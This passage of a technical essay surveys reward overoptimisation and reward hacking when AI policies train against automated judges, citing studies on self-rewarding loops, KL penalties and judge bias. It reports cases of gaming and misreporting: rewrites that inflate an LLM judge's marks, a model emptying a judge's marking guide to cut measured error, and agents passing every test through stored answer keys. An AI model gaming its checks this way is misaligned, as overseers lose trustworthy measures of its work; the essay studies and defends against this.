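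Training in which a policy receives rewards for only some of its attempts is called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Suppose the owner checks each output with probability ε and gives it a reward R. The program multiplies that reward by 1/ε, and gives every unchecked output a reward of zero. The expected reward for an output is then

ε × (R/ε) + (1 − ε) × 0 = R

On average, the policy trains on the same reward it would have received if the owner had checked everything. But the variance for a given output is R² × (1/ε − 1), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. With 20 checks in 10,000 outputs, ε is 0.002 and each checked reward is multiplied by 500. If R is always 1 or −1, the standard deviation for a single output is about 22 times the size of the reward. Averaged over the day, the signal is about as precise as 20 ordinary judgements.

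Using the judge's rewards can reduce this noise, as it does in an audit. Every output receives the judge's reward J, and a checked output also receives a correction of (R − J)/ε, so the expected reward is still R. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the standard deviation falls from about 22 to about 14, but the reward is still far too noisy to learn much from in a day.

Alternatively, the checks can train the judge, and the policy can train on the judge's scores alone. The backflip paper uses this method, and Christiano also outlines it in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. It replaces a signal that is right on average but very noisy with one that has little noise but includes every mistake the judge still makes. Inferring the quality of unchecked outputs from random checks also assumes that the policy behaves the same way whether or not the owner will check.

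### What an average can hide

Two hundred random judgements can measure a win rate to within a few points, but they often miss rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is seriously wrong, there is an 82% chance that a sample of 200 contains no failures. An owner who finds none in 200 outputs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which still allows up to about 150 failures among 10,000 daily outputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, the owner would have to judge about 3,000 outputs, or 150 days' worth of judgements. Waiting that long may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy paragraph, but not if the policy can send a client's confidential file to the wrong person.

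An average can also mislead when the sample and the outputs in question have a different mix of good and bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction that tolerates some changes of this kind. It uses human labels to estimate the probability q₁ that the judge accepts a good output and the probability q₀ that it rejects a bad one:

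true share of good outputs = (share the judge accepts + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge would accept 30% of the outputs of a policy that produced nothing good, and the formula would correctly return zero. If q₀ and q₁ are known, the formula stays unbiased when the share of good outputs changes, whereas Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates may become biased. But the formula is less precise. For a policy whose outputs are good half the time, 200 human labels split evenly between good and bad outputs give a 95% interval about 18 points wide, compared with 14 points for the owner's judgements alone and 11 for the prediction-powered method.

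The formula also requires q₀ and q₁ to stay constant, but they may change when the policy's outputs shift during training or move into a domain the judge handles badly. A judge's reliability can vary widely. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) identifies this variation as a cause of biased and unstable evaluations, and proposes estimating the judge's error rates separately for different groups of outputs.

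A domain that makes up 2% of the comparisons will contribute about four to a random sample of 200. If the judge's error rate in that domain jumps from 10% to 60%, its overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11%. The standard error on the overall rate is about two points, so the audit would almost certainly miss the change.

The owner can guard against this by sampling each domain separately and weighting the results by the known sampling probabilities. Kim gives an example with two equally large domains, where the judge's ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 human judgements overall, the best plan takes 94, with 33 from the first domain and 61 from the second. Sampling both at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small. Separate sampling is mainly useful for ensuring that every domain gets some human judgements, but a reliable figure for each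 domain takes many more. Without the automated judge, measuring the win rate to within a standard error of 3.5 points in each of ten domains takes 2,000 human judgements, or 100 days at 20 a day.

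## How optimising against a fixed judge causes drift

An audit measures how accurately the judge scores a policy's current outputs. Training changes those outputs by favouring those with the highest scores, which the judge tends to overrate. A judge can therefore be accurate on a random sample and still overrate most of the winners it picks. This happens even if the judge is never updated on new human judgements or the loop's own outputs.

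### Why selection favours overrated outputs

The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n outputs, and a program keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the judge's score is an output's true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner among 100 outputs then scores about 3.5 above the mean. Its true quality is only about 1.8 above the mean, and the judge's error accounts for the other half of the lead.

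Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The real share of a winner's lead is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Random errors of this sort waste effort, but true quality still rises with n. It falls only if the errors follow a pattern that selection can amplify. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true reward plus noise plus a bias from features such as wordiness or flattery. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may have learned to favour length. Selection then pushes the policy towards lengths at which extra words make an answer worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move into regions that the judge's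 training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score.

Rare, large errors are another danger. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but gets full marks, and the judge scores the rest exactly right. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average squared error is 0.001. A batch of ten outputs has a 1% chance of containing a worthless one, but a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance and a batch of 5,000 a 99% chance. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that the loss from such errors can grow in proportion to ε√n, where n is the batch size and ε² is the judge's average squared error on the policy's original outputs, so the loss can be large even when ε is small, if n is large enough.

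### The scaling laws of 2022

Measuring this effect with people would take a great many judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each of these smaller models, which served as judges, and tracked the gold score.

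The gold score rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n selection: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, whose average reward is set to zero. The coefficient α sets how fast true reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Both depend on the judge and the optimisation method. For best-of-n selection, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

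For example, take best-of-n selection with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The judges' scores rose roughly in proportion to d, so suppose this judge's score equals d.

| d | KL distance, in nats | Outputs per prompt | True reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 | 4 |

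True reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and falls back to zero at d = 4. The best of 22,000 outputs is no better than the best of six, although the judge scores it three times as high. The judge's scores don't show where true reward peaked.

Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the same coefficients, d would be about 20, or 400 nats, but the fitted coefficients differ between the methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL distance for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL distance to compare methods. A distance that is safe for one method may therefore be wasteful or harmful for another.

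Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Using GPT-4's verdicts in place of true reward, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

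### What more comparisons buy

The judges in Gao and colleagues' experiments did little better than chance, whatever their size, when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons gave a higher true reward and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference. An owner who judges 20 pairs a day would need 100 days to reach 2,000, although a judge that had already learned from other people's choices would not start from nothing.

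If extra comparisons improved the judge enough to halve β to 0.125, and α stayed the same, true reward would peak at d = 4 with a value of 2. With the weaker judge, true reward had fallen back to zero at that distance. But Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law linking α and β to the number of comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their judges, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the policy may travel, the attainable improvement is roughly proportional to

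√min(log M, K)

For the smallest judge, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve in log M did almost as well for that judge but worse for the larger ones. The fit was still about 95% when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

The formula implies that the permitted distance should grow in step with log M. A tighter limit gives up improvement the judge could have delivered, and a looser one risks overoptimisation. Under the formula, returns from additional judgements also diminish quickly. At 20 judgements a day, an owner makes 7,300 in a year and 73,000 in ten. If improvement is exactly proportional to √log M, the extra nine years raise it by only 12%.

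Those figures may be too pessimistic for a judge that generalises well. The theory treats the quality of each output as independent of the others, so comparing two outputs gives no information about any others. It also assumes that all the pairs were chosen in advance. The experiments used real reward models, which do generalise, but no human preferences, and they selected or reweighted existing outputs rather than training a policy.

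### When the judge is a language model

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed a similar split between scores and quality without any training, with human marks as the standard. For each of 23 college application essays, one copy of a language model acted as the judge, giving marks out of ten and written advice, and another copy rewrote the essay five times in response. The researchers ran every essay through four settings with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4, giving 92 sequences for each model. They hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays against the same criteria. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence.

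With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar marks, but the judge gave the rewrites much higher marks than the people did. In the last round, the human marks fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human marks levelled off after one rewrite or later declined.

One of their examples shows that small changes can be enough to raise the judge's marks. The judge's feedback was that the author should explore how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The rewrite reworded the opening paragraph and added two sentences at the end, starting "This experience shaped my understanding of leadership". The average of the judge's five marks rose from 7.6 to 8.6.

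The gap between the judge's scores and the human marks was clear when the two copies, judge and author, were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Another copy of the judge, which was given each essay on its own, stayed close to the human marks. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the judge and the author to misread the criteria in the same ways. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4, whose later rewrites did improve by human standards.

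Training against a language-model judge can do more damage. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to eight billion parameters to satisfy written lists of criteria, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, mark answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge would raise or lower all of that judge's scores equally, so it could not explain why the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell.

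Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. On science questions, the fall shrank from 21.5 points to 18.0 when 30% were ignored and 16.4 when 50% were. This barely affected training, with reward on the training task staying within about a point of the original and peak scores remaining similar. But performance still declined after the peak, and stopping the ordinary run there would have given a better policy than running any version to the end. To know when to stop, a developer needs judgements from outside the loop. An owner's audit of 200 outputs would detect a fall of 20 points but could easily miss a fall of three because of sampling noise.

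### What a KL penalty can prevent

Apart from retraining the judge, the usual defence is a KL penalty. The policy then maximises the judge's average score minus λ times the KL distance between the policy and the original policy. The best policy under this rule multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A large λ keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the judge learned from.

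The penalty limits improvement when it stops the policy at a point where optimising further against the judge would still raise the true reward. In the worked example, a penalty that stops the policy at d = 1 gives up a quarter of the attainable reward. With a better judge, for which β = 0.1, the true reward would peak at 2.5 when d = 5, but a policy stopped at d = 1 would reach only 0.9. The owner has to set λ without knowing β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. At a given KL distance it raised the judge's score but not the true reward, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

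Whether the KL penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. It proves that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high score at almost no KL distance while its true quality is no better than at the start.

Suppose the chance that the judge overrates an output by more than t points is 1/t². One output in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. If a policy gives such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10 points, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.08 nats. Rarer outputs can raise the score more with less divergence. One output in a trillion is overrated by more than a million points, and giving those 0.01% of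 the time adds at least 100 points for less than 0.002 nats. In both cases, almost all of the policy's outputs are unchanged, so its true quality barely changes.

With normally distributed errors, the same trick fails. An error six standard deviations above average occurs about once in a billion outputs. Giving such outputs 1% of the time would raise the average error by only 0.06 standard deviations and add 0.15 nats of distance. Shifting the whole distribution slightly towards higher scores gains about 0.55 standard deviations for the same distance. If the errors are also independent of true quality, part of that shift is real improvement. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper bound.

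Researchers tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring text. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from its starting point and raised its average score by less than 0.03. But they think the theorem's independence assumption probably fails in practice, so its reassuring result may not apply to real judges.

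Scoring outputs by win rate protects a loop only from the extreme failure caused by heavy-tailed errors, because a win rate cannot exceed 1 and heavy tails require unbounded errors. Quality can still fall, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where rewards also lay between 0 and 1.

### Pessimistic scoring and its price

A KL penalty discourages all departures from the starting policy alike, even where the judge is reliable. Pessimistic scoring lowers an output's score when the judge's estimate is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the need for this with two possible outputs, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Ordinary training favours that output because it ignores the uncertainty.

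A developer can measure uncertainty by training several judges and seeing where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules for combining their scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

pessimistic score = −λ × log(average of exp(−r/λ))

Here r is one judge's score and λ sets the degree of caution. When λ is very large, the formula gives the average score, and as λ approaches zero it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2λ).

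Suppose eight judges give an output 2 points and two give it −1. The average is 1.4 and the lowest score is −1. With λ = 1, the full formula gives about 0.4. With λ = 0.25, it gives −0.6, but the shortcut for normal distributions gives −1.8, which is lower than any judge's score. Such an excessive penalty makes the policy reject good outputs over a minor disagreement. Taking the lowest score can also do worse than taking the average, particularly when there are few judges or they make similar mistakes. And if all the judges overrate the same output, they don't disagree, so the formula applies no penalty. This is a serious weakness, given that a panel of 32 language models was worth only about two independent votes.

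Huang and colleagues took a different approach, replacing the KL distance with a chi-squared penalty. This grows with the square of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, so it punishes large increases for rare outputs much more severely. Leaving out constant factors, their bound on the shortfall from a better policy is

√(C × ε²) + λ × C + ε²/λ

where C measures how far the better policy is from the original one. The term λ × C is improvement lost to caution, and ε²/λ is the damage from overoptimisation. With C = 25 and ε = 0.02, the two are equal at λ = 0.004, and each is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If λ is ten times larger, the loss from caution grows to 1.0, the whole scale. If it is ten times smaller, the overoptimisation term does the same. With the best λ, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, and the bound does not get worse as n grows.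 Choosing that λ requires knowing C and ε, which an owner usually does not.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the chi-squared method is too conservative in practice. It prevents overoptimisation, but often struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n, because it also blocks better answers that are slightly unusual. They instead train a small network to predict the judge's internal features on typical answers, and subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the judge's score. Unusual answers lose more because the network predicts them poorly. They tested this on questions with known answers, selecting from up to 512 outputs. The table gives the percentage correct at the best n and then at n = 512.

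| Test | Judge alone | Judge with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Caution raised even the best scores here, and on the two harder tests, ignoring the judge altogether worked best. But these questions have a single right answer, and a competent model's typical answers are a good guide to what a correct one looks like. An owner with unusual tastes may most want outputs that the starting model rarely writes. The network would predict those badly, so the penalty would lower their scores as well as the scores of outputs that merely exploit the judge.

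## What changes when the judge learns from the loop

The defences described so far leave the judge unchanged. But a fixed judge eventually stops being useful for training, because once the policy's outputs satisfy every distinction the judge can make, they all score about the same. Many developers therefore let the judge learn too, either by having one model write and judge the outputs or by training two models in turn, each on what the other produces. According to Wang and colleagues, a judge that keeps up with the policy is less likely to be given outputs it cannot score, but the two may together arrive at a new way of earning high scores without quality.

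Training the judge also removes the fixed standard. If the average score rises from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5, the outputs may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Scoring the old outputs with the new judge would reveal simple leniency, but not a change in what the judge rewards. A judge that had learned to reward the policy's new habits would score the old outputs lower than the new ones, as it would if the outputs had improved.

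### A model that marks its own answers

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on two sets of examples from a public collection. The first set had 3,200 human-written answers, which taught the model to follow instructions. The second had 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote these judgements, each with a reason and a mark out of five, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had five steps:

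1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model marked each answer three times, and a program averaged the marks.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a pair, and training made the first more likely relative to the second.
5. The new model took over both the writing and the judging.

The first of the paper's three iterations was the training on human data, so the model judged itself in only two. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.9% after the first iteration, 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. GPT-4 did the grading, and the win rates were not corrected for answer length, which more than doubled on average. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later versions. They used another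 outside model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop training.

The model also became a better judge. Training on the human-checked examples raised its agreement with human rankings it had not trained on by 13.6 points, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two self-judged rounds added another 3 points, raising agreement to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The loop depends on how well the model judges its own new outputs, but these rankings don't measure that because they were of answers written by people.

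### Newer versions and who scored them

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model wrote answers, judged them, and also compared pairs of its own judgements, then trained on the judgements it preferred. Over four rounds, this raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% when only the writing was trained. This model's training also began with examples of judging based on human rankings.

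*SERL* (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning; Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used no such examples. The model, Qwen3-8B, wrote four answers to each prompt and compared every pair. Each answer's reward was based on its win rate in these comparisons. Each verdict received a reward of 1 if it agreed with the overall ranking and −1 if it did not. Training raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% without the reward for judging.

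That reward measures consistency, not agreement with the owner. A judge that always picks the more formal of two answers would be perfectly consistent, even if the owner dislikes formality.

Ou and colleagues also reran the two older methods on Qwen3-8B without the human-based examples. Yuan and colleagues' method ended at 51.2%, slightly below where it started. The meta-rewarding method reached 54.7% after one round and fell back to 52.5% by the fourth. These results suggest that the human examples contributed a lot, but they don't isolate that contribution, because Ou and colleagues are a rival team and used a newer model.

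*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model both to write difficult questions and to answer them. The rewards came from a fixed outside reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model, so the judge stayed the same as the questions changed. The trained model beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, close to the 40.9% from ordinary training on existing prompts. A model no better than the original would win about a third, because ties counted separately. With a different reward model, training sometimes led the model to answer most questions in Python code, whether or not that helped.

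| Method | Judge during training | Who scored the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself | GPT-4, with a check by the researchers on 50 prompts |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The policy itself, also trained on its reviews of its judgements | GPT-4 |
| Ou and colleagues | The policy itself, rewarded for consistency | GPT-4o and GPT-4 |
| Kuba and colleagues | A fixed reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model | GPT-4o |

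Only the first of these four evaluations had people compare the finished answers, and those people were the researchers. In the other three, another language model rated the results favourably. That is some evidence of quality, but a grader with the same preferences as the judge will also repeat the judge's mistakes.

### When self-judging brings real improvement

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* calls the underlying process sharpening. Training concentrates the model on answers it already rates highly. In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best new policy squares each old probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and each round starts from the previous policy:

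| Round | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |

If the prompt is a sum and the first answer is correct, accuracy has risen from 50% to 98% with no outside help. This can happen with real models. On a set of mathematics problems, one small model gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its wrong ones. But the model must already produce good answers reasonably often, or training has little to concentrate on.

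Sharpening helps when judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap between the two as positive when a checker choosing from several of the model's answers is right more often than a single answer is. The checker can be a majority vote. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and training on the vote makes the model worse. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found that this gap largely determines how much a model can improve itself, and that one version of it grows steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

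Now suppose the three answers are ways to decline an invitation, and the owner would choose the second. The model can easily write all three but lacks information about which one this owner prefers. Three rounds of sharpening reduce the owner's favourite from 30% of answers to under 2%. Further rounds would reduce it more, since they add no information about the owner.

A theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. The paper also uses the model's own log-probability as the reward. It proves that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. Its single-round analysis counts a failure when the model gives its own most likely answer at most half the time, so the loop that almost stopped writing the owner's favourite answer counts as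 a success.

### A judge's own style and its own mistakes

Language-model judges tend to favour their own writing, a bias called self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured it on medical questions by comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and judges also favoured answers from related models. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so judges seem to favour text like their own whether or not it is labelled.

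Removing the written marking criteria did not weaken self-preference either. Criteria do help against some other biases. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them with length, formatting or tone. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 36% of the time without criteria and 75% with them. Written criteria may therefore stop a judge from rewarding padding, but an owner should not expect them to remove its preference for its own style.

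In a loop with one policy, a uniform bonus for the model's own writing would cancel out, because the model wrote all the candidates. If the owner's writing competed against the policy's, the bonus would put the owner's text at a disadvantage. The bias also may not be uniform. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A judge that prefers text it predicts well would keep choosing the policy's most typical answers, which is another way sharpening could happen.

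When the judge learns from the loop, its mistakes can also train the next judge. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) introduced errors into correct rewards to see which kinds did the most damage. Rewarding wrong answers was worse than failing to reward right ones, because training then reinforced the wrong answers. In real self-rewarding runs, errors in the rewards accumulated. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a self-play experiment by Zhou on school mathematics in which the judge passed more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat. The errors also carried over to judges from other model families, so a second language model might not have caught them.

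A bias does not always grow when a model trains on its own outputs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeated this kind of training and found that traits usually stayed the same or faded. When a trait did grow, the text often collapsed into repeated fragments or strings of emoji, which an owner would notice at once. The paper is less reassuring about training on preference pairs, the method Yuan and colleagues used, where a KL penalty may not prevent slow drift in broader behaviour.

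A judge can also learn from the loop without training on its own verdicts. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge alongside one model that sets tasks and another that solves them. It ranked the answers in each of the judge's training pairs by how the models had produced them. The solver's answer ranked above the task-setter's, because only the solver trains to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task ranked above one written in a single attempt. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, whereas two earlier methods got worse after two rounds. On open-ended tasks it scored 8 points higher than the alternative.

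This is the best evidence here that a judge can learn usefully without new human judgements, but the judge began as an existing reward model. Its training pairs are also not fully independent of its errors, because the solver is trained to score well with the judge. If the solver learns to pad its answers, pairs that rank them above the task-setter's can train the judge to favour padding. The other pairs rank fuller answers higher, which suits many tasks but not an owner who wants a two-line reply.

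### Less variety, and progress in circles

Loss of variety limits what the owner can correct, because the owner can only choose among answers the policy still writes. In the invitation example, a batch of five answers would include the owner's favourite for 83% of such prompts at first, but for only about 8% after three rounds of sharpening.

A loop can also cycle, with each version beating the last but no overall improvement. Version 2 might beat version 1 by being more detailed, version 3 might beat version 2 by being friendlier, and version 4 might beat version 3 by being as brief as version 1. A judge whose standards change between rounds can produce such a cycle, while a fixed reward model that gives each output one number cannot. Testing each new policy against several older ones, not only its predecessor, would help to expose the cycle.

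Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found a related kind of cycling in the questions a loop generates. They studied R-Zero, in which one model writes reasoning problems and another learns from the majority vote among its own solutions. R-Zero penalises similar questions within a batch but keeps no record of earlier batches. The penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but the questions increasingly repeated those of earlier rounds. Many also differed only on the surface, as when a puzzle about chickens and rabbits requires the same reasoning as one about cars and wheels.

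R-Diverse stores past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. A program first translates each question into code, so that the comparison depends on the reasoning instead of the wording. The solver also practises on some old questions. The 4-billion-parameter starting model averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics tests. R-Zero raised this to 49.1%, but typically stalled or declined after three rounds. R-Diverse reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five. The tests have known answers, so these gains don't depend on a judge's taste, but they also don't show that more varied questions would teach a model an owner's preferences.

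### A toy loop with a known target

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) describes a loop small enough to measure completely. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs, and Sarr assigned each a true quality in advance. One small network is the policy and another is the judge, whose judgements partly match the true quality at first. The judge then learns from the policy's outputs.

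In the basic version, true quality rose in the first round and then almost stopped rising. By the third round, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge's scores kept rising while their agreement with true quality fell. Sarr then tried several changes. The table gives average results at the end of training, with agreement measured as a rank correlation (1 is perfect).

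| Version | True quality | Judge's agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge learns after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Judge never learns | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Several judges, with scores averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge returns to its starting state at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge learns once every ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with corrections from a small set of true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
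| True quality continually guides the judge | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Updating the judge more slowly helped more than freezing it. But the slower updates used the loop's own outputs, so this result doesn't give an owner a reason to refresh the judge less often. Corrections from true labels, the closest equivalent to human judgements, added a small further gain. The last version needs constant access to the target, which no real owner can provide, but it shows that the judge caused the earlier plateaus, rather than any limit on what the policy could achieve.

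The experiment has no language or prompts, and Sarr reports the best setting tried for each change. With so few runs (five for the basic version), the difference between 1.91 and 1.98 could easily be chance. Robotics research gives some support for letting a judge learn when real-world results provide a check. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, describes two robot tasks in which refitting the judge on the robot's own attempts gave success rates 8 to 12 percentage points higher than keeping it fixed.

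### Judge errors in working systems

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of running self-improving systems for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. These systems rewrite a model's instructions rather than its weights, but they also keep whatever scores best. Wahi lists eleven ways the evaluation failed.

In an early prototype, one model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The model replaced the entire marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Anyone reading a single verdict would have seen the failure, but the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the system adopted the empty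 guide.

Other agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. In a compliance system, faulty software had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, and the loop deleted correct rules to match the reversed decisions. Because a few human judgements can steer a whole loop, an error in recording them can do a lot of damage.

Wahi's remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule the judge and to plant test cases that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect score indicates cheating. This catches broken formats and stolen answers, but mechanical checks cannot measure whether an owner would like a paragraph. The evidence consists of documented failures from tests with 9 to 100 cases each, so it does not show how common such failures are.

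Six rounds of rewriting the code judge's marking guide brought only limited gains. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also describes VeriFine, a system that did better by involving people. When VeriFine's policy stopped improving, an agent revised the judge's marking guide and asked human experts to settle disagreements. On driving questions, the correlation between the judge's and humans' ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

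## How much human data has kept self-improving loops on course

VeriFine's human experts improved a judge, but that result does not show how much of their help the judge needed. Other researchers have varied the amount of human input to a self-improving system, or compared a little input with none. In most of these studies, people supplied something other than preferences, such as exam questions with answers or recordings of their driving.

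### A few thousand questions with answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added human examples to R-Zero, the question-writing loop whose gains typically stall after three rounds. Their system, R-Few, starts with two copies of one pretrained model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The human examples are questions with answers from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 items mined from the web. One version of R-Few used a random 1% of these, about 2,300, and another used 5%, about 11,600. Training went like this:

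1. A program put between zero and five human examples, chosen at random, into the challenger's prompt. With zero examples, the challenger wrote freely, as in R-Zero.
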